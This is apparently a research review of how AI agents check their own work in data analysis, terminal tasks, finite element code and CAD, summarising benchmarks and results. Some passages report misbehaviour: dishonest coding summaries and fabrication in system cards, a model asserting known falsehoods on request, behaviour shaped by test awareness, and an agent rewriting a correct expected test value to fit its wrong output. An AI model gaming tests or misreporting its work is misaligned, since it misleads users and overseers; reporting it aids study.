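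Some problems appear only after a query has run. In one case, an agent combined two tables with an inner join, which keeps only the rows that have a match in both, and lost a year of data without raising an error. With RADAR, the agent had inspected the data, and the recorded output showed that the year was missing, so it could repair the join. When a query returns no rows, RADAR checks the values and keys involved and reports what it finds, but the agent decides whether the empty result is correct.

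### Which errors became rarer

The table compares the two systems on the same 1,054 tasks. The percentages are shares of delivered answers.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Nothing delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Transformation errors, such as a bad join | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Scope and selection errors, such as the wrong rows | 17.6% | 15.6% |

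These shares imply that transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, but scope and selection errors fell only from about 171 to 161. Scope and selection errors make up more than half of the silent errors that remain with RADAR.

The rules account for only part of the improvement. RADAR made 377 silent errors when Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, along with the feedback and repairs that depend on them. It made 409 when they instead removed the exploration stage, in which RADAR gathers relevant rows and passages from the files before starting the analysis. Gathering good evidence first seems to matter at least as much as running checks during the analysis.

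DS-STAR may also have performed below its best in this comparison. It answered 22.8% of the hard DABStep questions correctly, whereas Nam and colleagues reported 28.6% with the older DeepSeek-V3. RADAR reached 47.1%, so that difference could explain only part of its lead. On the 72 easy questions, RADAR answered four fewer correctly than DS-STAR.

### Why the wrong rows are hard to catch

RADAR's rules detect conflicts between a query and what the system has observed in the data. A scope error usually creates no such conflict. For example, an analyst may want average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. A query that omits the exclusion still uses existing columns and values and returns a reasonable number of rows, even though it doesn't match the question. RADAR relies on the language model to interpret the question, and in this case the model has already misread it.

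An agent could write down its interpretation of the question before writing the query, so that a program or a person can check the query against it. Dutta and Moharir tested a version of this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions. In one condition, the model wrote its query directly, and in another, it first wrote a contract listing the tables, filters, groups and formula it intended to use.

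| | Queries that ran | Right answers | Right answers from an invalid computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query written directly | 84 | 20 | 11 |
| Contract first | 82 | 24 | 11 |

With the contract, 58 of the 82 queries that ran gave a wrong answer, compared with 64 of 84 without it. That is four more right answers in 100 questions, which could easily be chance. The same model writes the contract and the query, so it can misread the question the same way in both. A contract is likely to be more useful to a person who knows what the question meant.

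The last column gives the number of right answers whose queries did not match the reference computation, although some of these queries may be legitimate alternatives.

A simpler cause of many scope errors is that the agent doesn't know what the codes in the data mean. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The model answered each question three times under each of four conditions, so each row of the table covers 90 runs.

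| | Ran | Right | Silent errors | Wrong filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71 | 25 | 46 | 39 |
| With a description of the dataset's codes and units | 69 | 46 | 23 | 4 |
| Description, up to three attempts with error messages | 90 | 69 | 21 | 2 |
| Description, up to three attempts without error messages | 87 | 69 | 18 | 3 |

The description reduced wrong filters from 39 to 4 without any checking. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect in astrophysics, where an agent scored 0.15 without domain background material and 0.85 with it. Without the material, most of the agent's failures came from code that ran but gave plausible, wrong results.

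Extra attempts helped largely by rescuing programs that had failed, many of them only because they imported a module that the safety check banned. The system retried only when a program failed a safety check, crashed or produced malformed output, so it never retried after a silent error.

Sending the original request again, without mentioning any failure, produced as many right answers as showing the model the error message. The comparison is too small to rule out a difference of about 12 points either way, but it suggests that some of the benefit of self-debugging may come from trying again.

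Necula also found that a benchmark can make correct answers look like silent errors. In an earlier run, the instructions didn't specify how to label ranking entries or write units. The third condition scored 53.3% in that run instead of 76.7%, mostly because the grader rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Some of the 405 silent errors in the audit of DS-STAR could have a similar cause, since *DSGym* (2026) reports annotation errors and vague formatting instructions in several widely used data-science benchmarks.

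### Unable to see the problem, or never asked?

Agents also overlook visible problems. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on tools that returned faulty results. One request was for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure along with the year. Three agents presented it as the current population, while the other two noticed the year and gave the latest figure.

Every agent did worst on tests where a result was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty but came with no error code. The strongest agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, passed 29 of these 40 tests and 76 of the other 80. The weakest, which ran on Llama, passed 13 of the 40 and 64 of the other 80.

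Greater skill at the task doesn't necessarily protect an agent from bad data. In a small pilot for *SARC-DQ* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to decide how much stock to order, sometimes with an out-of-date price. It acted on the old price 42% of the time and never flagged it. With a simpler prompt, the old price didn't affect the agent's orders, but only because it hardly took prices into account.

These agents might have been unable to recognise the problems, or they might have recognised them if prompted to look. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, try to separate the two explanations with DiscRun-Bench, a set of 33 task variants, based on ten groups of datasets, in which agents prepare raw data for analysis. The data contain hazards such as unconverted units, gaps in coverage and survivorship bias, which arises when a dataset includes only the companies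 or people that lasted. Only some of the prompts mention a hazard.

The benchmark scores the agent's prepared data and written answer separately. A program compares the data with the correct values, and a keyword search checks whether the answer names the hazard.

Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scaffold, a fixed procedure around the model. The model first writes a short plan with the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover, then does the task as usual. A verification step reviews the submitted answer and the result of an automatic format check. If something is wrong, the scaffold either sends corrections back for another attempt or refers the task to a person.

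| | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of naming hazards | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average task score | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Share of tasks passed | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Haiku's rate for hazards that the prompt didn't mention rose from 0.57 to 0.74. The scaffold contains no information about the dataset, so Haiku must have been able to recognise many of the hazards it had failed to mention.

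That doesn't hold for every hazard or every model. Without the scaffold, Haiku missed only one of 19 unit-conversion hazards but all 18 cases where the data didn't match the format in the accompanying documentation. The larger Sonnet missed no unit-conversion hazards but still missed 18 of 19 format mismatches, so size alone didn't help with those. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing from the scaffold.

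### How much the self-critique contributed

Chen and Arifuzzaman went through the transcripts of the runs and divided the gain in Haiku's average score among four causes.

| Cause | Change in score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better first attempt thanks to the plan | +0.103 | 57% |
| More tolerant reading of the submitted answer | +0.087 | 48% |
| New attempt after self-critique | +0.011 | 6% |
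| Tasks that got worse | −0.019 | −10% |

In 22 of 147 runs without the scaffold, Haiku submitted an otherwise acceptable answer inside one extra layer of formatting, and the benchmark's strict program counted it as invalid. The scaffold removes that layer through tolerant reading, which does not involve any checking.

The 6% is a rough estimate based on reading transcripts, not on an experiment with the new attempts switched off. The comparison covers 39 task settings with three runs each, or 117 runs, so a gain of 0.011 equals about 1.3 runs going from zero to full marks. One or two lucky runs could double the share or reduce it to zero. The 48% is also uncertain, because Chen and Arifuzzaman could regrade only about 30% of the answers with formatting failures. They estimate that the share could be anywhere from 14% to 71%.

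Self-critique also contributes little partly because the verification step is given the answer but not the data, so it can do little more than reread what the agent wrote. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest adding quick tests of the files the agent produced, which might make the step considerably more useful.

The keyword search can also miss a good warning phrased in unusual words, or give credit when an agent uses the right words but doesn't act on them. In one run, GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the documentation in its explanation, but its code didn't follow the policy they described. The plan may also have steered Haiku towards words on the list. Chen and Arifuzzaman tested this by leaving out tasks whose vocabulary overlapped with the scaffold's prompts, and the rate of naming hazards still rose by at least 0.125.

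The rate also covers only hazards that really exist in the data, so false alarms don't lower it.

### What an explicit request to check can do

A more direct way to test whether agents need prompting is to give a model the same faulty task with and without a request to look for faults. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,800 programming problems in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*. They inserted a false comment or hint into some problems and deleted information the model needed from the others. One prompt contained only the faulty problem, and the other added an instruction to check the premises for errors before answering.

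The table gives the share of faulty problems in which the model reported the fault.

| | Unprompted | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 12% | 71% |
| Average of all 15 models | 28% | 65% |

All 15 models reported more faults when told to check, and the average more than doubled, so they could recognise many of the faults they had failed to mention without the instruction. Even when told to check, they missed about a third of the faults.

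Li and colleagues gave the instruction only with faulty problems, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate. The instruction also implies that there may be a fault to find, and the visual critics that spoiled good charts show how much harm such a suggestion can do. In addition, the problems are general programming tasks, and a missing constant in a short prompt is easier to notice than a missing filter in a long analysis.

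*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines formatters, which turn a tool's raw output into text for the agent. A badly worded formatter can make an incomplete result sound complete, leading the agent to a false conclusion. Verifiers from other companies accepted all 90 false answers about scope, completeness or uncertainty when the formatter's wording was misleading, but none of the same answers when it was clear.

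The experiment then used 46 false answers to vary the information the verifiers received and the question they had to answer. Asking them directly whether the answer was correct didn't, on its own, reduce the number they accepted. Supplying the missing facts without changing the question reduced it somewhat. They rejected all 46 only when they had both the missing facts and the direct question. In the programming problems, by contrast, the prompt often contained evidence of the fault, so asking for a check could be enough.

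DS-STAR's verifier can't see the file descriptions and is prompted to judge whether the work is sufficient, not whether it is correct. Rewording the prompt alone would probably catch few scope errors, because the verifier would still lack information about what the files contain and what their codes mean.

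## Terminal agents that test their own solutions

DS-STAR's verifier could only read a script and its output, and the verification step in the scaffold that Chen and Arifuzzaman tested did not receive the data. A terminal agent has more freedom because it works through a command line, where it can open any file, run any program and write new tests for its own solution.

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues measured how well ten terminal agents test their own solutions. They ran each model three times on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks in which an official program grades each result. All ten models ran in Terminus-2, a simple agent framework whose basic instructions don't tell the model to test its work.

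### Finding the first complete solution

The final grade doesn't show whether an agent's check was right, because the agent may have changed its solution after checking it. Luo and colleagues therefore grade the first complete solution separately. In one task, the agent must fill two gaps in a proof that n + m = m + n. The proof is written in Coq, a language in which a computer checks every step.

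1. The agent writes a proof without gaps. Three language models, acting as judges, read the record of the run and mark this command as the point where a complete solution first exists.
2. When a program replays the run up to that point, the proof fails the official grader, so the first solution is wrong.
3. The judges look at what the agent did next. It compiled the file and got an error message, so its check exposed the error.
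4. The agent corrects the proof, compiles it again without an error and stops. The final file passes the official grader, so the error counts as repaired.

The judges see the record but not the grade, and they classify only the first round of checks. An error counts as detected if the output of a check clearly contradicts the task, even if the agent overlooks the contradiction, so the agents may have noticed fewer errors than the detection rate suggests. A check can also be very narrow. For example, a solution passes if the agent lists a directory to confirm that a file exists and the file is there.

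The judges also make mistakes. On 20 runs with human-corrected labels, each judge got between 77% and 87% right. Luo and colleagues use majority votes, which should help, but they report their results to more decimal places than the method justifies.

### What the checks caught

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases, and every model did so in at least 98%. These checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors exposed. The table gives the percentages for each model.

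| | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0 | 63.4 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
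| Qwen3.5-122B | 24.8 | 62.8 | 44.7 | 36.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 66.0 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25.3 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19.9 | 71.5 | 43.9 | 25.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 29.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Average | 31.9 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 |

When a check signalled an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time (between 85% and 99%, depending on the model). A pass was much weaker evidence, since only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were right. That was still about 20 points higher than the 31.9% of all first solutions that were right. The main problem was that many wrong solutions passed. False alarms were less of a problem, since 90.25% of the right solutions passed.

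The four models that solved the most tasks had the lowest detection rates, probably because their errors are harder to find rather than because they are worse at checking. Strong models make fewer of the mistakes that a compiler or a missing file would expose, so a larger share of their errors can be found only with a well-chosen test. The same four models repaired 68% to 76% of the errors they detected, compared with 24% to 55% for the Qwen models.

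Luo and colleagues emphasise that repair rates and final accuracy are almost perfectly correlated across the models (r = 0.98). This is weak evidence that better repair skills alone would close the gap between the models, because repaired errors count towards final accuracy and a model that is good at a task will usually be good at fixing a failed attempt at it.

### How much the solutions improved

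Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, with gains ranging from 14.6 to 36.5 points. Self-checking helped much more here than in most of the results on arithmetic or charts, where another review often gained little or did harm. Terminal agents have an advantage because they get new evidence each time they run something.

Errors caught in the first round of checks and then repaired account for an average of about 18.5 points of the rise, estimated by multiplying each model's share of wrong solutions by its detection and repair rates. Most of the other 7 points or so probably come from errors that the first round missed and the agents fixed later, perhaps after a second test. Such errors seem to account for nearly half of DeepSeek's 36.5-point rise.

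The pass reliability of 51.52% therefore applies to an early stage of the work, not to the final solution a user receives. On these tasks, about 79% of GPT-5.5's final solutions were correct, compared with 64% of its first solutions that passed its own tests. There is no corresponding figure for the last check before an agent stops, which would be the most useful one to a user.

Some of the 25.4-point rise may also come from ordinary drafting. The judges had to mark the earliest complete attempt, even if the agent later called it preliminary. A programmer who writes a quick draft and uses the compiler to find mistakes would have a low first score and a large rise without having misjudged any finished work. Luo and colleagues didn't run the agents with checking switched off, so their results don't show how much of the rise came from checking and how much from drafting.

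### Training on the agent's own attempts

Distillation, a common way to improve a weak model, trains it to imitate a stronger one. If the stronger model does the whole task, the weaker model is trained on examples of checking and repairing the stronger model's solutions. When deployed, it has to check and repair its own solutions, which contain different mistakes.

Luo and colleagues propose letting the weaker model start, in a method they call Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD):

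1. The weaker model works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, takes over in the same conversation and environment. A temporary instruction tells it to test the solution, repair any defect and test again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the official grader, and delete the temporary instruction from the record.
4. They train the weaker model to reproduce only the stronger model's part. Its own part stays in the record as context.

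Right solutions are useful as well, because they let the weaker model learn when to stop.

The table compares SCVD with ordinary distillation on the same training tasks. It shows the percentage of tasks solved on TerminalBench and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The training tasks did not come from SWE-bench Verified.

| | TerminalBench, untrained | Ordinary distillation | SCVD | SWE-bench, untrained | Ordinary distillation | SCVD |
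|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

SCVD raised TerminalBench scores by 10 to 17 points and beat ordinary distillation by 4 to 9. It also avoided most of the drop in SWE-bench scores that ordinary distillation caused. After training, the models used slightly to moderately fewer total tokens per task because they took fewer, longer turns.

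Better checking explains only part of the gain. On average, SCVD made first solutions 5.5 points more accurate and increased the subsequent improvement by 7.2 points. It beat ordinary distillation by an average of 7.1 points, about 4 of which came from better first solutions. The better first solutions are surprising because the training never rewarded the models for imitating a first solution. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may change how a model approaches a task from the start. They don't report detection and repair rates after training, so it is unclear whether detection or repair improved.

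A separate experiment supports training the smallest model on its own attempts. The model solved 33.3% of the tasks after training on continuations of its own solutions, about 31.5% to 32% when the solutions came from the two larger models in its family, and 29.2% when they came from GLM-5.2. Scores varied by several points between runs, so this ranking is uncertain.

### Agreement between runs

If one check is unreliable, a user could instead run the agent several times and trust an answer that recurs. This works well for random slips, because five runs with independent arithmetic errors will hardly ever arrive at the same wrong number. But it is a poor safeguard if the agent misunderstands the task in the same way each time.

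In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He counted a task as a silent semantic failure if the model submitted a fix in all five runs and none of the fixes passed the project's tests.

| | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs whose fix passed | Tasks with silent failure, out of 50 | Share of failed runs that these tasks account for |
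|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

In one of these tasks, Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, silently converts certain arrays when a user adds them to a table. The right fix is to remove the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and added a warning. GPT-5 misread the bug report in the same way, and all five of its fixes failed too.

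Mehta then measured how similar the five wrong fixes for a task were. On a scale where 1 means the same content, they scored between 0.80 and 0.91 on average, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for fixes from different tasks. He concludes that agents rebuild the same wrong fix each time. The baseline is weak, though, because two fixes for the same bug usually edit the same few lines, even if they contain different mistakes. Measured by text overlap, the wrong fixes scored only 0.18 to 0.39, so many were related rather than identical.

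Silent failures are better compared with all the fixes a model submitted for the same task, right or wrong. Mehta seems to have used the same measure of overlap for both. If so, silent failures were less alike than fixes in general for GPT-5 (0.27 against 0.29), Gemini (0.39 against 0.42) and Llama (0.26 against 0.31). Only Claude's silent failures were more alike (0.18 against 0.13). So similarity between runs was a poor guide to whether a fix was right.

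The same results can give a rough estimate of how reliable a numerical answer would be when repeated runs agree on it. Suppose each fix were a single number, and the five wrong fixes in a silent failure all gave the same number. Claude got 27 tasks right in every run and failed 7 silently, so 27 of its 34 unanimous answers, or 79%, would be right. That is higher than the 65% for a single run, but if errors were independent, it would be close to 100%. GPT-5 passed 111 of its 250 runs, so it can have passed at most 22 tasks all five times. It had 19 silent failures, so at most 54% of its unanimous answers would be right.

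Using a different model for the second run helps if the two models misread different tasks. But the overlap that Mehta reports implies that about 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures were also silent failures for Llama. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 12 or 13, because Llama failed on so many tasks. More encouragingly, 16 tasks produced silent failures in only one of the four models.

Mehta also tried to prevent misreadings. When the models were asked to explain the bug before editing, the share of fixes that passed went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. When GPT-5 was asked to write a failing test first, 44.0% of its fixes passed, though its silent failures fell from 19 to 16. If the model bases the test on the same misreading, the wrong fix will pass.

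In another experiment, he fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave the agent the bug report. Every model edited the code anyway in 60% to 90% of runs. Luo and colleagues found false alarms on only about 10% of correct solutions. The bug report probably explains much of the difference, since it gave the agents reason to think something was wrong, much as the visual critics' instructions encouraged unnecessary changes to good charts.

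All four of Mehta's models are at least a generation old, and the experiment covers only 50 tasks. Current agents probably have lower rates, but a stronger model can still misread a request the same way five times.

### What agents report about their own checks

Users often learn the result of a self-check only from the agent's summary, so the check is of little use to them if the agent misreports it. AI companies publish some evidence about such misreporting in system cards, the testing reports they release with new models.

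Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of how honestly models summarise their coding work. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases and Fable 5 in 4.6%. However, even an honest summary can report only the errors that the agent knows about. An agent can truthfully report that all its tests passed and still have the wrong answer. In the study by Luo and colleagues, nearly half of the first solutions that passed were wrong.

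Anthropic also reviewed 886 sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5 for everyday work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarizes the review, lists six recurring kinds of failure. For example, the model presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

Opus 4.8 had similar faults. In its system card, Anthropic gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, and labels two as fabrication and two as skipping an easy check. Yet in the terminal study, Opus 4.8 checked its first complete solution every time. The two findings are compatible because Luo and colleagues count any check of the result, even one that only confirms the output file exists and would miss a wrong number.

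Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But when a system prompt asked it to assert something it knew to be false, and it judged the harm to be low, it complied more often than other recent Claude models.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 raises a different problem, which is that a model can sincerely misjudge its own work. In a biology trial that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model was very capable at computational analysis but overestimated how novel its ideas were.

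Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic found signs that this suspicion shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Honesty rates from such audits may therefore be higher than in ordinary use, and they describe only one company's models.

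### How far the results apply to numbers

The 61.43% detection rate covers errors of all kinds, and Luo and colleagues don't separate out wrong numbers. The rate for silent numerical errors, which cause no crash or missing file, is probably lower. Suppose 40% of the wrong solutions crashed or lacked a required file, and the checks exposed all of these. An overall rate of 61% would then mean the checks exposed only about 35% of the other wrong solutions.

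The environment often helps a terminal agent find mistakes in ways that don't work for a wrong number. In an example from Luo and colleagues, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. The script uses the server's address as the database name, attaching a value to the wrong entity. When the agent tries the script on a realistic address, it gets an error message that no such database exists. A script that reports that South produced 74 thousand tonnes instead of 47 will not trigger an error message.

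The repair rate, by contrast, may be too high for terminal tasks. In VisAudit, agents fully repaired about two thirds of altered values once they knew that one value was wrong. But an agent that knows South's bar should be 47 has to change only one value, while some terminal tasks need a completely different solution once the first one fails.

Luo and colleagues' instruction for the stronger model in SCVD is a useful guide to checking numbers. It forbids taking the expected result from the program under test and recommends using a separate reference implementation or a property the agent can derive independently. The existence of a file or a successful compilation counts as supporting evidence at best. When a check fails, the agent must find out whether the check itself is wrong before changing the solution, which should reduce the damage from false alarms.

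For the two plants, the agent could add up the company's output directly from the source file with a different tool. This would catch a mistyped 74 or a merge that duplicated rows, but not a misread question. When the right answer is an approximation, as in much engineering code, the agent also has to decide how large a difference to accept.

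## Engineering code and models with numerical tolerances

Engineering checks, like checks on values read off a chart, usually accept a number within a tolerance of the correct one. Two studies from November 2026 examine such checks, one for simulation code and the other for computer-aided design.

The simulation study concerns finite element analysis, which computes stresses, flows or temperatures by dividing a body into a mesh of small pieces, called elements, and solving simplified equations for all of them together. A finer mesh usually gives a more accurate answer, but still an approximate one.

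### What makes a good numerical test

The most direct test compares the program with a known exact solution. If a beam sticks out of a wall and carries a load F at its free end, that end moves by

δ = FL³ / (3EI),

where L is the beam's length, E is the stiffness of its material, and I measures how strongly its cross-section resists bending. I depends on the direction of the load, since a plank bends more easily lying flat than standing on edge. Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2025), in *FEM-Bench*, include a faulty program that swaps the values of I for the two directions. In one of their tests, the end of the beam should move by 0.032 mm, but the faulty program gives 0.021 mm. If the beam were square, the two values would be equal and the faulty program would pass.

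A second kind of test uses a conserved quantity. The wall has to push back on the beam with a force equal to the load, and in a steady flow, as much fluid has to leave a pipe as enters it. These tests also work for complicated bodies with no exact solution, but they are weaker. For example, the faulty beam program passes because it still gives the right force at the wall.

The third kind is a convergence test, which checks whether the error shrinks at the expected rate as the mesh gets finer. If the error is e(h) with elements of size h, the observed order is

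p = log₂[e(h) / e(h/2)].

For a second-order method, the observed order p should be about 2, so halving the element size should cut the error to a quarter. To measure the error, programmers often choose a solution first and work out which problem it solves. For example, *Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* (2026) uses the temperature T = sin(πx) sin(πy), which solves the heat equation −∇²T = q if the heat source q is 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy). The program receives this source and must reproduce the temperature. The observed order was 2.00.

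A convergence test can expose errors that a single comparison would miss. If a program overstates how well a material conducts heat by 1%, its temperatures stay about 1% too low however fine the mesh. A comparison with a 5% tolerance would pass, but a convergence test would show that the error stops shrinking as the mesh gets finer. The observed order of convergence also needs a tolerance. In the same heat-transfer paper, a method with a theoretical order of 1 had an observed order of 0.81, which the paper describes as consistent with the theory.

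### Agents that test finite element code

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 finite element tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks include simulating metal that deforms permanently, thin plates that bend, glued surfaces that separate and solid bodies that vibrate. An independent program ran each submission on inputs the model hadn't seen. To pass, the submission's results had to match those of a reference program within the tolerance on every input.

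Hamdi and colleagues also had the models write tests. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected the planted faulty versions. A model's skill at writing engineering code was a poor guide to its skill at testing it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87.1% of single attempts), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only 54.1% of the time, but 74.3% of its tests succeeded.

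Six of the models then worked as agents in two frameworks. SimpleAgent lets a model run Python or submit its code, and accepts a submission only if the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands also provides a command line, a file editor and a web browser. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed the independent tests.

| | Single attempt | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
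| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 65.9 | 44.7 |

Running and revising code raised the average from 59% to about 70% with SimpleAgent and 63% with OpenHands. OpenHands did worse partly because 83 of its 510 attempts ran out of tokens or time, compared with nine for SimpleAgent. Some OpenHands agents also downloaded material from the benchmark's public repository, which contained tasks from the earlier study, so the OpenHands scores may be slightly too high.

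The agents submitted code in 926 attempts, and 249 of these final submissions were wrong, so about 73% were correct. The study of terminal agents reported no figure for the last check before an agent stops, and this 73% is a rough equivalent for one kind of engineering code.

### How wrong code passed the agents' own tests

Hamdi and colleagues had three AI judges examine the records of all 249 failures. The table gives the share of failures with each weakness. The shares add up to more than 100% because many failures had several weaknesses.

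| Weakness | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube, and it failed on distorted elements |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of its equations, among other things, as confirmation that they were right |
| Expected result contained the same error as the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading in its code and its tests |
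| Agent adjusted the test or its interpretation to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's last edit led to negative values for accumulated permanent strain |
| Pass condition was too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement |

In the last example, Luna wrote a program that calculates how a solid body moves under a sudden load. Its test used a fixed tolerance larger than the expected movement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Luna's program passed this test but then failed all six independent checks.

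The same mistake is easy to make with the beam. If the end should move by 0.032 mm and the test allows a difference of 0.1 mm, a result of zero passes. A relative tolerance of 1% would allow a difference of only about 0.0003 mm, so it would reject both zero and the faulty program's 0.021 mm.

Overly loose conditions were the least common of the six weaknesses, though. The agents far more often tested too few cases or relied on properties that a wrong program can also have. A cube, like a square beam, is a poor test case because its regular shape can hide errors that appear in other shapes.

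The shares are somewhat uncertain because the judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 failures, and a fourth model decided the rest. More importantly, Hamdi and colleagues didn't examine the successful submissions. Many of those may have had equally narrow tests, so the shares don't show how much each weakness raises the risk of failure.

### A separate tester

In another experiment, one model wrote the code and a second model tested it. The tester worked from the task description and could run the program but not read its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only the tester could approve a submission.

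With GPT-6 Astra as the coder and Fable 5.1 as the tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 70 for Astra in single attempts. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct, only one more than for Fable in single attempts. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test either model as an agent on its own, so part of Astra's gain may come from running the code rather than having a separate tester.

In one run, a tester found an error that comparison with an exact solution had missed. Fable wrote a program for a rubber-like material and compared it with an exact solution for a body that deforms evenly. The largest difference was about 0.00000000001. Astra, the tester, then found failures with other loads and meshes. After one correction, Astra moved the whole boundary of a body by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one didn't. Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative,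 and the corrected program passed all 27 of Astra's tests as well as the independent ones. A good set of tests should include both comparisons with exact solutions and checks of general properties.

### Measuring parts in computer-aided design

In computer-aided design, an agent writes code that builds a three-dimensional part, and a program can measure the part exactly. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) includes 13 tasks, such as building a flange, a bushing or a stepped shaft, with 122 checks in total. Different measurements catch different errors. A hole that stops halfway through a plate has the right diameter and position but the wrong depth. A feature on the wrong face may leave the volume unchanged, but it shifts the centre of mass.

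Four models attempted each task three times in each of three set-ups:

- **Single attempt.** The model writes the code once and never sees the result.
- **Tool use.** A program builds each version and returns its measurements, but not the target values or the grader's verdict. The model can declare the part finished only after seeing the measurements of its latest code.
- **Several agents.** The same model acts in turn as planner, coder and checker, and the checker sees the measurements.

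Rodrigues and colleagues count an attempt as a silent failure if the agent declares the part finished and the part is a valid solid, but at least one measurement is outside its tolerance. The table gives results for 156 attempts in each set-up.

| | Single attempt | Tool use | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 100 | 121 | 96 |
| Parts declared finished | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| Share of those that were correct | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
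| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Average tokens per attempt | 946 | 4,370 | 5,066 |

Tool use produced 21 more correct parts and 17 fewer silent failures than single attempts, but used 4.6 times as many tokens. It also caused no false alarms, since the agents declared every correct part finished. The checker in the third set-up held back 11 correct parts. That set-up used the most tokens and produced slightly fewer correct parts than single attempts, mainly because its coder often failed to build a valid solid.

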